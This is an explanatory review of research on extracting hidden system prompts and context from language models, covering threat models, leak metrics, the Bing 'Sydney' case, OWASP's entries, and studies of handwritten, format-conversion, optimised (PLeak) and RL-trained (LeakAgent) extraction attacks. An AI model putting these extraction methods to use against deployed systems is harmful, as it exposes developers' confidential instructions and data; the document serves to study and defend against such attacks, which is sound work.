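# Do language models leak the text in their context window when users try to extract it?

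## What counts as leaking the context window

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a person types a question into a chatbot, the model receives the question together with instructions from the company that built the product, earlier turns of the conversation, and often documents, stored notes about the user and descriptions of tools. The context window is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. Chat products show the user only some of this text. Hidden text is the part that the developer does not intend the user to see.

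A model leaks its context window when its reply reveals hidden text. A verbatim leak reproduces the text word for word, or nearly so, and a semantic leak conveys its content in other words. Either can happen by accident, but most of the research deals with deliberate attempts that use an extraction query, a message written to make the model reveal hidden text.

Some of these people want to copy a product. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, point out that many services consist of a publicly available model plus a carefully written set of instructions, so anyone who obtains the instructions can largely reproduce the service. People also sell such instructions on online marketplaces. Many other attackers are just curious, while some want to learn a service's internal rules so they can get around them, or hope that a developer has left a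 password in the text.

### What the model receives

Models process text in chunks called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, and a rare surname might take three or four. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so the reply grows one token at a time. Any token in the context window can affect each step. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so at each turn of a conversation it has to receive the earlier turns again.

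Suppose a library runs a chatbot, and a reader types "Can I renew this again?" The library's application adds other text before sending the question to the model, and the question can easily be the smallest part of the request. The application puts a paragraph of instructions before the question, fetches a page of the lending rules that seems relevant, and attaches a description of a tool that looks up loans, including the names of the fields the tool expects. If the chatbot has a memory feature, the application may also add a note from last week's conversation.

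The common practice of fetching documents to suit the query is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The paragraph of instructions is the system prompt, which is text from the developer or provider that comes before the user's messages and sets out the task, tone and limits.

Applications label each item with a role. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, supports four roles (system, user, assistant and tool), and some providers have a separate developer role. Software then joins the labelled messages into a single sequence of tokens for the model, with special tokens marking the boundaries between messages. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat mark the boundary between system prompt and user query, while older models such as GPT-3 and the original LLaMA received the two as one string with no marker between them.

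The markers affect behaviour because developers can train a model to treat text differently depending on how it is marked. Several developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions take priority over lower-level ones, such as a user's. But the markers are only tokens in the sequence, and the model can still access all the text they mark.

### Hidden from the user, open to the model

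"Hidden" means that the user interface does not show the text. If the library's system prompt limits renewals to two, the model can apply that limit only if it is in the context window. No setting lets text influence the reply while keeping it unavailable to the process that writes the reply.

*Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), a developer's post on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, contrasts the context window with ordinary software. A database can restrict who may read each record, and it can encrypt a file. A system role or a label saying "developer instructions" may change how the model interprets a passage, but it neither restricts access to the text nor encrypts it. An instruction not to reveal the system prompt is also text in the same window. It may well lower the chance of a leak, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

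Eric ran a small experiment in which he wrote an invented policy containing a unique code string and three facts. He put it in the system prompt, a block inside the system message marked as developer instructions, a note made to look like a retrieved document, or the description of a tool. For each placement, he sent a Gemma 4 model ten requests. Five asked only for a harmless summary of public text, and five asked for both the summary and the policy. The model revealed none of the policy in its replies to the twenty requests for only a summary. When asked for the policy as well, it correctly gave at least two of the three facts in nineteen of twenty replies. In the one failure, the policy was in the tool description.

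This test used one model and one short policy, and the author judged the replies, so it can't rank the four places by risk. It does illustrate that the label on a passage may matter little once the passage is in the request. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have seen twenty clean replies and might have concluded that the policy was safe.

The application's one reliable control is choosing what to send. Eric treats assembling the request as the first line of defence because no reply can reproduce a document that the application left out.

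### What the attacker can and cannot do

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Most work on extraction assumes, with variations, that the attacker has access similar to an ordinary customer's. The attacker can send text, see the replies and try many times, but has no access to the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) or to the probabilities it assigns to tokens.

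Zhang and colleagues put this in symbols. A service holds a secret prompt p. When a user sends a query q, the service passes both to the language model and returns the result:

f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

The attacker sends a series of queries a₁, …, a_k and assembles a guess from the replies:

g = reconstruct(f_p(a₁), …, f_p(a_k))

Here "reconstruct" means any processing of the replies, such as picking the most plausible one or translating them back into English. The attack succeeds if g contains p. Zhang and colleagues set k at about 100 because services charge for queries and limit how fast people can send them. Recovering a single prompt from GPT-4 cost them less than a dollar. They also assume that the service resets after every query.

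Both assumptions probably understate what a determined person could do. Someone with time and a second account can send thousands of queries, basing each one on the last reply. Starting a new conversation for each query also rules out extracting the text gradually over several turns, which real chat products allow. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what dedicated attackers could achieve.

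Researchers who write the hidden text themselves can check a guess against it, but an outsider attacking a commercial product has only the replies. Those replies may contain a plausible prompt that the model invented and that was never in its context window. Zhang and colleagues handle this by comparing the replies to different queries about the same prompt. If many different queries produce the same text, the model is less likely to have invented it. They trained a small separate model to estimate confidence from that agreement.

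Private text can also escape in ways that fall outside this threat model. A model can recite passages from its training data, but those come from its weights, not from the current request. An intruder can copy stored conversations or prompts from a provider's servers without any reply from the model. In a timing side channel, an attacker infers something about other text from how quickly the system responds. For example, a service may answer faster when it has recently processed the same opening words.

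### The first cases

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro gave the attack its early name, prompt leaking, in their November 2022 paper *Ignore Previous Prompt*. In prompt leaking, the user's text makes a model print the instructions for its task. They distinguished this from goal hijacking, in which the user's text makes the model do something other than its assigned task. Their experiments used GPT-3 models, which had no separate roles for developer and user. The developer's instructions and the user's text arrived as one string, and the model could tell them apart only by their wording.

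A case in February 2023 made the problem widely known. Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print what appeared to be its system prompt within days of the chatbot's preview opening. The text gave the chatbot's internal name as Sydney and listed rules for its behaviour, including one against disclosing that name. Microsoft later acknowledged that Sydney was an internal code name.

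That acknowledgement was unusual. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar claim about Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, as an example of the anecdotes that prompted their work. They observe that people who extract prompts from products seldom have the real prompt to compare with the result. A screenshot of a convincing system prompt shows that a model produced the text, but not whether the text is accurate or how often the same trick would work on another prompt. Establishing either requires tests in which the researchers know the real prompt in advance.

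### How OWASP classifies the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a foundation whose lists of common software weaknesses many companies use as checklists. The 2025 edition of its list for applications built on language models gives system prompt leakage its own entry, in seventh place. That entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, states that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a database password, the developer's mistake was putting it there. A prompt that reveals which users have which permissions is a problem because the developer left the model to enforce them, a job for ordinary code that applies the same check every time.

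OWASP adds that keeping the exact wording secret would achieve little, because someone who uses an application for long enough can work out many of its rules from its responses. For example, a bank's chatbot that refuses every transfer above $5,000 reveals its limit without quoting its instructions.

The 2026 edition broadens the category. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a trade press article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists "hidden context exposure" in eighth place and says that it can include system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas (the formal descriptions of tools) and policy information. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security company, says that this is the 2025 entry with a new name and a wider scope. OWASP's own announcement, OWASP (2026), does not name the ten entries, so the account of the renaming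 relies on people who have described the document itself, though their descriptions agree. Eric, who checked his post against the document, gives the same name and number. He also reports that the definition now covers inferring or reconstructing hidden material as well as extracting it, which clearly includes semantic leaks.

According to Invicti, the new text treats exposure as something that amplifies other risks, with a severity from informational to critical depending on what an attacker can do next. A leaked tool description might be useless, or it might be the last piece of information an attacker needs to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) misuse its permissions.

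The eighth-place ranking mostly reflects practitioners' judgement about priorities, so it doesn't show how often models leak. According to Invicti, three-quarters of the weight came from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

OWASP and Zhang and colleagues differ in emphasis, and the difference depends on what the hidden text contains. OWASP recommends moving the sensitive item somewhere the model cannot reach, which works completely for a password. For Zhang and colleagues, the prompt may be the most valuable part of a product. OWASP's remedy does not work for a company whose asset is the wording of its instructions, because the model needs that wording to behave as it does. It also does not work for a private document that the model has to consult to answer a question. For such text, the rate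 at which models leak matters a great deal, even to a developer who has fully followed OWASP's advice.

### Measuring a leak

The leak rate that researchers report can depend heavily on which replies they count as leaks. Zhang and colleagues tested the smallest Llama-2-chat model on a set of prompts that give a model a role, such as a food critic. From the same set of guesses, they counted 14.4% of the prompts as recovered by their strict measure and 76.5% by their looser one.

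The strict measure, exact match, counts a guess as a success only if it contains every sentence of the hidden text unchanged. Zhang and colleagues check each sentence separately because models tend to add an opening such as "Sure, here are" or turn a paragraph into a numbered list. A guess still fails if it changes a capital letter or adds a space.

The looser measure is token recall, the share of the hidden text's tokens that appear in the guess in the right order. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

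token recall = length of LCS(hidden text, guess) ÷ number of tokens in the hidden text

Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as approximately recovered when token recall is at least 90%, and that threshold has become the usual one.

An invented example shows how the measures come apart. Let the library's system prompt be these twenty words, and for simplicity count each word as one token and ignore punctuation:

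> You are a helper for Oakfield Library. Never renew a loan more than twice. Send all complaints to Mrs Penrose.

An extraction query brings back a near copy:

> You are a helper for Oakfield Library. Never renew any loan more than twice. Send complaints to Mrs Penrose.

The near copy has "any" where the prompt has "a", and it omits the word "all". The other eighteen tokens appear in order, so token recall is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%, which just passes the threshold for approximate success. The reply fails exact match because only the opening sentence matches the prompt exactly. One more wrong or missing token would have lowered recall to 85%, below the threshold, though the attacker would have learned the same things.

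Now suppose that the model answers with a paraphrase:

> This chatbot serves Oakfield Library. Readers may extend their borrowing two times at most, and Mrs Penrose handles grievances.

The only tokens the paraphrase shares with the prompt, in order, are "Oakfield", "Library", "Mrs" and "Penrose". Token recall is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. The paraphrase fails both measures by a wide margin, but it reveals almost everything in the prompt.

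Embedding similarity detects leaks of this kind. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between u, the embedding of the hidden text, and v, the embedding of the guess. It equals u·v ÷ (|u||v|) and approaches 1 as the directions of u and v converge. The paraphrase would score high, but a wrong guess on the right subject can also score high. A reply that allowed ten renewals instead of two would differ from the paraphrase in one detail, and its embedding would probably differ very little. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable, so a threshold from one study can't be applied in another that uses a different model.

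Many researchers instead have another language model compare the hidden text with the reply and judge whether the reply reveals the content. A judge model can detect paraphrases and changed details, such as "ten" in place of "two". However, its verdicts depend on its instructions and are sometimes wrong, so studies that use one should check a sample of its verdicts against those of human readers.

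| Reply to the extraction query | Exact match | Token recall (90% needed) | Embedding similarity | A careful judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | Pass | 100%, pass | Highest possible | Leak |
| Near copy | Fail | 90%, pass | Very high | Leak |
| Paraphrase | Fail | 20%, fail | High | Leak |

Eric's experiment shows this divergence. He decided in advance to test whether each reply contained the policy's unique code string character for character, and whether, on his own reading, it gave at least two of the three facts. Of the twenty replies to extraction requests, ten passed the first test and nineteen passed the second. In all nine replies that passed only the second, the model had put a backslash before each underscore in the string, a convention of the formatting language Markdown, so the string would have looked almost the same to a person but did not match exactly.

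Exact match is still the right measure for a password, since a password with one wrong character is useless. Token recall can mislead when the hidden text is long. A reply can miss 200 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt and still pass, and those 200 might include the only line that anyone wanted to protect. A reply that contained only that line would score close to zero.

Rates also depend on what researchers count as one trial. A per-attempt rate is the share of single queries that succeed, while a per-prompt rate is the share of hidden texts that the attacker recovers after using all the queries allowed. In Eric's experiment, the code string came out in ten of twenty attempts, a per-attempt rate of 50%. But each of the four places gave up the string at least twice in five tries, so an attacker with five tries would have recovered it from all four.

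If each attempt to extract a prompt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 3% and k at 100, that is about 95%. So even if a developer correctly reports that 97% of extraction queries fail, an attacker who can make 100 attempts could still expect to get the prompt.

But attempts are rarely independent. The same 3% could arise because three prompts in a hundred leak to every query and the other ninety-seven never leak, in which case a hundred attempts would recover no more than a single attempt. A per-attempt rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so a study has to report results for each prompt, or give the per-prompt rate and the number of queries used to measure it.

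Per-prompt rates also depend on how a study decides that a prompt was recovered. Some researchers count a prompt as recovered if any reply matches it, which assumes the attacker can recognise the right reply among the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues allow the attack only one final guess, chosen without access to the true prompt. This standard is harder to meet and closer to the situation of someone attacking a real product.

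## Controlled tests with fixed lists of extraction queries

Researchers can measure leaks most directly by placing text they have chosen in a model's context window, sending a fixed list of extraction queries, and comparing the replies with the hidden text. They can also send the same list to many models. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2023, and many later tests follow their design.

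### The 2023 results

Zhang and colleagues wrote five extraction queries by hand, most of which asked the model to repeat the earlier text of the conversation. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase these into 100 more, giving 105 queries for each hidden prompt. Because GPT-4 was expensive to test, they sent it only the 15 queries that had worked best on a separate set of prompts. They tested eleven models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-chat, and Alpaca and Vicuna, which academic researchers made by training Meta's models further.

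The hidden prompts came from three sources. Unnatural Instructions supplied 500 mostly brief task descriptions that a language model had generated. Another 200 were opening messages, none longer than 256 tokens, from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. The last 153 came from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, a public list of role descriptions, which are the closest of the three to real system prompts. None of the models were told to keep the prompt secret, and no filter checked their replies.

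The table gives per-prompt rates for six of the models, averaged over the three sources. A number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters (weights).

| Model | Exact match | Token recall of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
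| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different averages for some models, such as 83.5% for GPT-4.) These rates are high given how little effort the attack took, and fairly strict in one respect, since they count only the attacker's single final guess. Boundary markers made little difference, since Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 receive them and leaked about as much as the models without them.

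The exact-match rate is much lower than the rate on the looser measure because one altered sentence fails the whole prompt, and longer prompts have more sentences to alter. If a model copied each sentence perfectly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a one-sentence prompt 95% of the time but a ten-sentence prompt only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The results by source roughly fit this pattern. For GPT-4, the gap between the two measures was 6 points on the brief task descriptions (70.0% against 76.2%), 26 on the role descriptions (68.0% against 94.1%) and 36 on the ShareGPT messages (52.0% against 87.6%). The looser measure is probably the better guide for someone who wants to copy a product.

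### Adding a warning to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues had used variations on a few simple requests, all against undefended prompts. In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared many kinds of query and tested whether a written warning in the prompt helps prevent leaks. They used the instructions of 197 custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people build on ChatGPT, as the hidden text. They sorted extraction queries into 14 categories and wrote three for each. In one category, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. In another, the user buries the request among irrelevant instructions, and in a third, the user sets up an imaginary situation in which no rules apply. Ten further queries each combined two categories. They counted a leak when token recall was above 80%, a lower threshold than the usual 90%.

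The best single query recovered 99% of the prompts from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with no warning in place. But when Wang and colleagues averaged the rates for the best query in each of the 14 categories, they got 54%. For the GPT-3.5 version of the same month, the two figures were 84% and 32%. Both figures in each pair come from the same model and hidden prompts, so a researcher with a different list of queries could have reported either one.

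They then repeated the test with 14 warnings collected from the internet and from the custom GPTs. The table shows the success rate of the best single query, with the second column averaged over the warnings.

| Model | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 99% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 91% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 84% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 94% | 57% |
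| Gemini Pro | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 92% |

So a warning nearly stopped these queries from working on GPT-4 but did almost nothing on the two models with open weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had given its November versions stronger safety training. If so, the gain did not last in GPT-3.5, because the January version leaked about as readily as the June version. Longer warnings generally worked better than short ones.

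The combined queries extracted more of the prompts defended by warnings than the simple queries did, at least on the commercial models. On Gemini Pro, the best combined query recovered 80% of defended prompts, compared with 60% for the best simple query. On GPT-4, the best combined query still recovered only 5%. A developer who tests a warning only against simple queries may therefore overestimate how well it works, by an amount that depends on the model.

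### A 2025 test on GPT-4.1 and smaller models

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3 (8B), Falcon-3 (7B), Gemma-2 (9B), GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. (The Gemma model they cite is TxGemma, a variant for research on medical therapies, so its results may not hold for ordinary Gemma-2.) They wrote three types of query. The first gives the model step-by-step instructions for producing its system prompt, and the second shows it examples of good and bad answers. The third, which they call an extended sandwich, places the request between two harmless questions and ends with a reminder to add no introduction.

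Das and colleagues tested each type of query on two public sets of short system prompts and one set of longer ones. They counted a success when the embedding similarity between prompt and reply was at least 0.9. GPT-4 leaked 99.2% of the prompts in one of the short-prompt sets to the sandwich query, but only 45.5% of the longer prompts to the step-by-step query. GPT-4.1's leak rates ranged from 28.7% to 80%. These rates are reported separately for each query type, so they are closer to per-attempt rates than to the per-prompt rates of 2023, when an attacker could draw on up to 105 replies. An attacker who tried all three types on GPT-4.1 would have recovered at least as many prompts as with the best type alone, and probably more.

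Das and colleagues also report that their step-by-step query far outperforms earlier methods. Its exact-match score was 87.4% on Llama and 71.5% on Falcon, while the 2023 queries of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.4% and 0%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the 2023 queries work. Exact match here requires the reply to contain only the hidden prompt, so a reply that leaks the whole prompt counts as a failure if it opens with "Sure, here it is". Das and colleagues designed their queries to suppress such openings. They also took the older scores from a 2024 paper, published before Falcon-3 came out, so the compared scores come from different models.

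Das and colleagues recorded no leaks from GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 when they added a safety instruction to the prompt, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4. However, in every row of the Das table, the rates under this defence are exactly the same for all three query types. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce identical rates, so the individual figures may not be reliable.

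### Model size and ability

Zhang and colleagues expected weaker models to leak less, since a model has to follow the attacker's request to leak anything. They compared each model's leak rate with its score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and found a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in leak rates (0.28² ≈ 0.08). With only eleven models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.75, so the result is also compatible with no relationship.

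The pattern is clearer within a single model family. The average rate for Llama-2-chat rose from 87.0% at 7B to 92.3% at 13B and 95.2% at 70B. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, isolated the effect of size more carefully with Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Their leak rates also rose with size. Pythia models have no special training to follow instructions, so the increase probably has more to do with larger models being better at copying text from the context window than with their being better at following instructions.

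How well a model follows instructions also seems to affect how much it leaks. Wang and colleagues found that undefended models leaked more if they scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following. Some of the more elaborate queries, such as one that splits the request into pieces for the model to reassemble, worked only on GPT-4 because the other models could not carry them out. But GPT-4 was also by far the best at obeying a warning. When instructions conflict, a capable model follows the one that takes priority, and training can change which one that is.

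This may be why the pattern does not carry over to newer models. The rates reported by Das and colleagues, averaged over all query types and prompt sets, are 53% for GPT-4.1, 85% for GPT-4, and 81% to 88% for the three small open models. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of 41 more recent models, also found that OpenAI's GPT models resisted most strongly, although its attacker adapted its queries instead of using a fixed list. Size is now a poor guide to leakage across developers because the larger commercial models have also had more safety training.

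### Length

Longer prompts are less likely to leak in full but can be more likely to leak in part. Liang and colleagues grouped prompts into six length bands, from 16 to 1,024 tokens, and measured leaks from Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. The share of prompts that the models reproduced in full fell as length increased. But the chance that Llama-2-7B would leak at least twelve consecutive tokens rose with length, and was close to 100% for prompts averaging 663 tokens. A long prompt gives the model more opportunities to make a copying error, but also more passages to copy correctly. A particular rule inside a long system prompt may therefore be no safer than it would be in a short one.

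Each band had only six prompts, and the results varied widely from query to query, so the curves are better evidence of the overall trend than of precise rates.

Das and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that short prompts are more vulnerable for every model and query they tried. The figures below average their rates over the three query types and, for short prompts, over both sets.

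| Model | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 91% | 82% |
| Falcon-3 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemma-2 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 69% |

For GPT-4.1 and Gemma-2, the long set leaked more than either short set under all three types of query. This may be because success was measured by a similarity score for the whole text, which can stay high when a few sentences of a long prompt are missing but drop noticeably when a heading is added to a short one. The sets also differ in subject and style, so length may not explain the difference. Either way, the newest model in the test does not show the pattern that Liang and colleagues found for complete copies.

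### The form of the hidden text

Developers usually write tool descriptions in JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to organize names and values. Liang and colleagues compared 332 such descriptions with natural-language prompts of similar length (256 to 1,024 tokens). Short fragments of both leaked about equally often. The rate of complete copies was almost zero for most of the natural-language prompts, but the models could still reproduce some of the tool descriptions in full.

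The result surprised Liang and colleagues because the tool descriptions contained web addresses and generated keys, which should be hard to copy. A model may slightly reword a natural-language sentence without being asked and still keep its meaning. JSON leaves less room for paraphrase, which could explain the difference, though they did not test this. For developers, the result means that the part of the context window least like prose may be the easiest to recover exactly. The later fixed-list tests by Das and colleagues did not include this comparison, so it is unclear whether the result holds for newer models.

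### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Liang and colleagues proposed that models leak text more easily when it resembles what they already know. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Text that the model finds predictable has a low perplexity.

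Across 748 cases, prompts with lower perplexity tended to leak more, and the few with a perplexity above 50 leaked relatively little. But low perplexity, a sign that text is familiar to the model, was not enough to make a prompt leak. Phi-1.5 failed to reproduce most of the prompts, even though most had a low perplexity for that model too.

This correlation could have other causes, such as the prompts' length or subject. Liang and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by rewriting the prompts to change their perplexity and trying again on Llama-2-7B. The original prompts had an average perplexity of 38, and the model reproduced 37% of them in full. Rewriting them to lower the average to 24 raised the rate to 67%, as the hypothesis predicts. But rewriting them to raise the average to 52 also raised the rate, to 59%.

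They suggest that the second set leaked because a language model had rewritten it, and such text is familiar to models. That may be right, but the rewritten prompts had higher measured perplexity, so if it is, perplexity misses part of what makes a text familiar. The rates also varied between queries, by 15 to 20 percentage points either way. It is plausible that familiar text leaks more easily, and half of this test supports the idea, but the evidence comes from two small models from 2023. A developer could not rely on odd wording for protection.

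### Open and indirect requests

An open request asks for the system prompt outright, while an indirect one disguises this as another task, such as repeating, translating or reformatting earlier text. Liang and colleagues found that indirect requests recovered more than open ones on the larger Pythia models, and concluded that the gap can be wider for large models with instruction training. Such models have learned to refuse requests they recognise as extraction attempts, but may not refuse one that looks like ordinary editing.

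This condition has the best support on newer models. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, 2026) wrote 80 system prompts containing things such as keys and confidential policies. They kept the 46 that all seven of their models refused to reveal when asked openly. They then used a single template to ask for the instructions in different formats, changing only the format's name. Another model judged the replies and counted partial and paraphrased disclosures as leaks.

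The results depended heavily on the format. GPT-4.1-mini leaked 96% of the prompts when the request named one common format for configuration files, 24% when it named JSON, and 7% when it named Morse code. In their worst formats, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked 63%, GPT-3.5 87% and Llama-3-8B 89%. The rates for these three models are only possible with sets of about 30 prompts, not 46, so they are harder to compare. Sahu and colleagues first checked that each model could produce the formats. They think the models treat a request for structured output as a harmless conversion, regardless of the text they are converting.

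Open requests scored 0% in this test only because Sahu and colleagues had removed the 34 of 80 prompts that did not get consistent refusals. Open requests were therefore still a real risk in 2026. The experiment shows that a refusal to an open request predicts very little about the response to the next request. Adding one word to a template's description of a format consistently raised the leak rate, and two requests with the same meaning often had different outcomes.

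In *Just Ask*, 86% of successful extractions used only basic techniques, and only leading commercial models required more elaborate ones. With the GPT models, the attacker had to gather the prompt over several turns, which a list of single queries cannot do.

### Public prompts, few defences and older models

Nearly all the hidden text in these tests was public or synthetic, since researchers need to know it in advance. If familiar text leaks more easily, this inflates the measured leak rates. Newer models may well have seen Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts during training, and synthetic prompts may be easy for a model to copy because another model wrote them. A company's private instructions could be harder to copy than either. None of these studies measured the difference, which would require a set of unpublished prompts written by people.

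The hidden texts were also short compared with prompts that include tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Zhang and colleagues left out ShareGPT messages above 256 tokens, and Liang and colleagues used texts of up to about 1,024 tokens. Das and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, so no model they tested could have reproduced a longer prompt in full.

The headline rates mostly describe prompts with no protection, so they can greatly overstate the risk for a product that includes even a written warning. On GPT-4, such a warning cut the rate from 99% to 3%. But the same kind of warning left Llama-2-chat at 90%, so it can't be assumed to protect every model.

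The tested models are also getting old. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 50 system prompts from public collections, with 200 extraction queries for each model. The benchmark is one of the most recent, but its three models are Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their open weights make them convenient to study, but they are much smaller than the models behind most commercial chatbots. The newest OpenAI and Google models in the fixed-list tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

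Finally, a fixed list measures resistance only to the queries on it. If a model refuses all 105, someone may still find a 106th that works, and the sensitivity to single words that Sahu and colleagues observed makes this quite likely. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), an AI agent under human guidance revised its approach after each refusal instead of using a fixed list. It obtained a secret code from 296 of 363 models, all of which had explicit instructions to protect it.

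## Controlled tests with attackers that search and adapt

Tests that use a fixed list of queries leave out attackers who respond to a refusal by trying something different. Attackers can search in advance for queries that work on a model they control, or adapt during the attack by using each reply to choose the next query. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses "adaptive" only for attackers who refine their queries using the target's replies, denial messages and failed attempts. Two well-known automated methods, PLeak and LeakAgent, do most of their learning in advance, while a newer one, JustAsk, learns during the attack, as human attackers do.

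### Optimising queries on a stand-in model

Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, treat the search for an extraction query as an optimisation problem. The attacker cannot see inside the target, so they practise on an open model whose weights they have. They give this stand-in a few system prompts of their own (16 in the default set-up) and look for a short query q that makes it as likely as possible to repeat them. For the first t tokens e₁, …, eₜ of each practice prompt e, the quantity to minimise is

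loss(q, t) = − Σ (1/t) × [log P(e₁ | e, q) + … + log P(eₜ | e, q, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over the practice prompts. A low loss means that the stand-in, given the prompt and the query, would probably start copying the prompt.

Even a 12-token query has too many possible wordings to test them all, so PLeak uses the stand-in's gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would lower the loss most. It then measures the actual loss for the best candidates, keeps the best one and repeats until no replacement helps. The target is at first the opening 30 or 50 tokens of each practice prompt, and PLeak lengthens it in steps because a model that has copied the start of a text tends to continue. The search takes about two hours on one data-centre graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters. The attacker then sends several finished queries to the real target and keeps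 the longest text that any two replies share.

Hui and colleagues tested PLeak on five open models and five sets of prompts. On average, 90% of replies to its queries contained the whole prompt, compared with 23% for the best of Zhang and colleagues' handwritten queries. The gap was wider on OPT, which was not trained to follow instructions (95% against 14%), than on Vicuna, which was trained on conversations (75% against 34%). Handwritten requests have little effect on models that do not follow requests, so these older models made optimisation look especially useful.

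Hui and colleagues also tried PLeak on 50 applications from Poe, a site that hosts chatbots, choosing ones with public system prompts so that they could check the results. Four queries optimised on LLaMA-2 recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, compared with 20% for the handwritten queries. The PLeak queries also included a request for the text in a slightly altered form, to get past any filter that checked replies for the prompt. The full prompt appeared in 72% of replies to PLeak and 24% of replies to the handwritten queries. Hui and colleagues attribute about 50 percentage points of PLeak's 72% to the altered form, so without it PLeak would have been at roughly 22%, no better than the handwritten queries.

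Optimised queries have worked poorly on later models. In *LeakAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran PLeak on two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B. Replies to PLeak's queries scored only about 0.1 on a textual similarity scale from 0 to 1, while replies to a set of 11 handwritten queries scored between 0.45 and 0.71.

### Training a model to attack

LeakAgent uses a second language model to write the queries instead of searching over tokens. Nie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B as the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In each round, the attacker writes a query of 15 to 64 tokens, the target replies, and a program compares the reply with the hidden prompt, which the researchers know during training.

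LeakAgent rewards the attacker for partial leaks, because almost every early query would score zero under an all-or-nothing reward and the attacker would learn very little. The program slides a window of the prompt's length along the reply and counts the words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each stretch into the prompt. The closest match determines most of the reward, and a small part depends on whether the reply is about as long as the prompt. LeakAgent also adds a bonus for queries unlike earlier successful ones, so that the attacker does not keep repeating one trick.

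Nie and colleagues trained on 88 prompts from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts and tested on 58 others. They took each method's five best queries, sent them repeatedly, and scored the reply closest to the real prompt. The table shows average similarity on their word-based measure. Fuzzing makes random changes to existing queries and keeps those that work. The GPT-4o agent rewrites its queries after seeing the results.

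| Target | Handwritten | Fuzzing | GPT-4o agent | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.569 | 0.252 | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.706 | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.448 | 0.660 | 0.568 | 0.806 |
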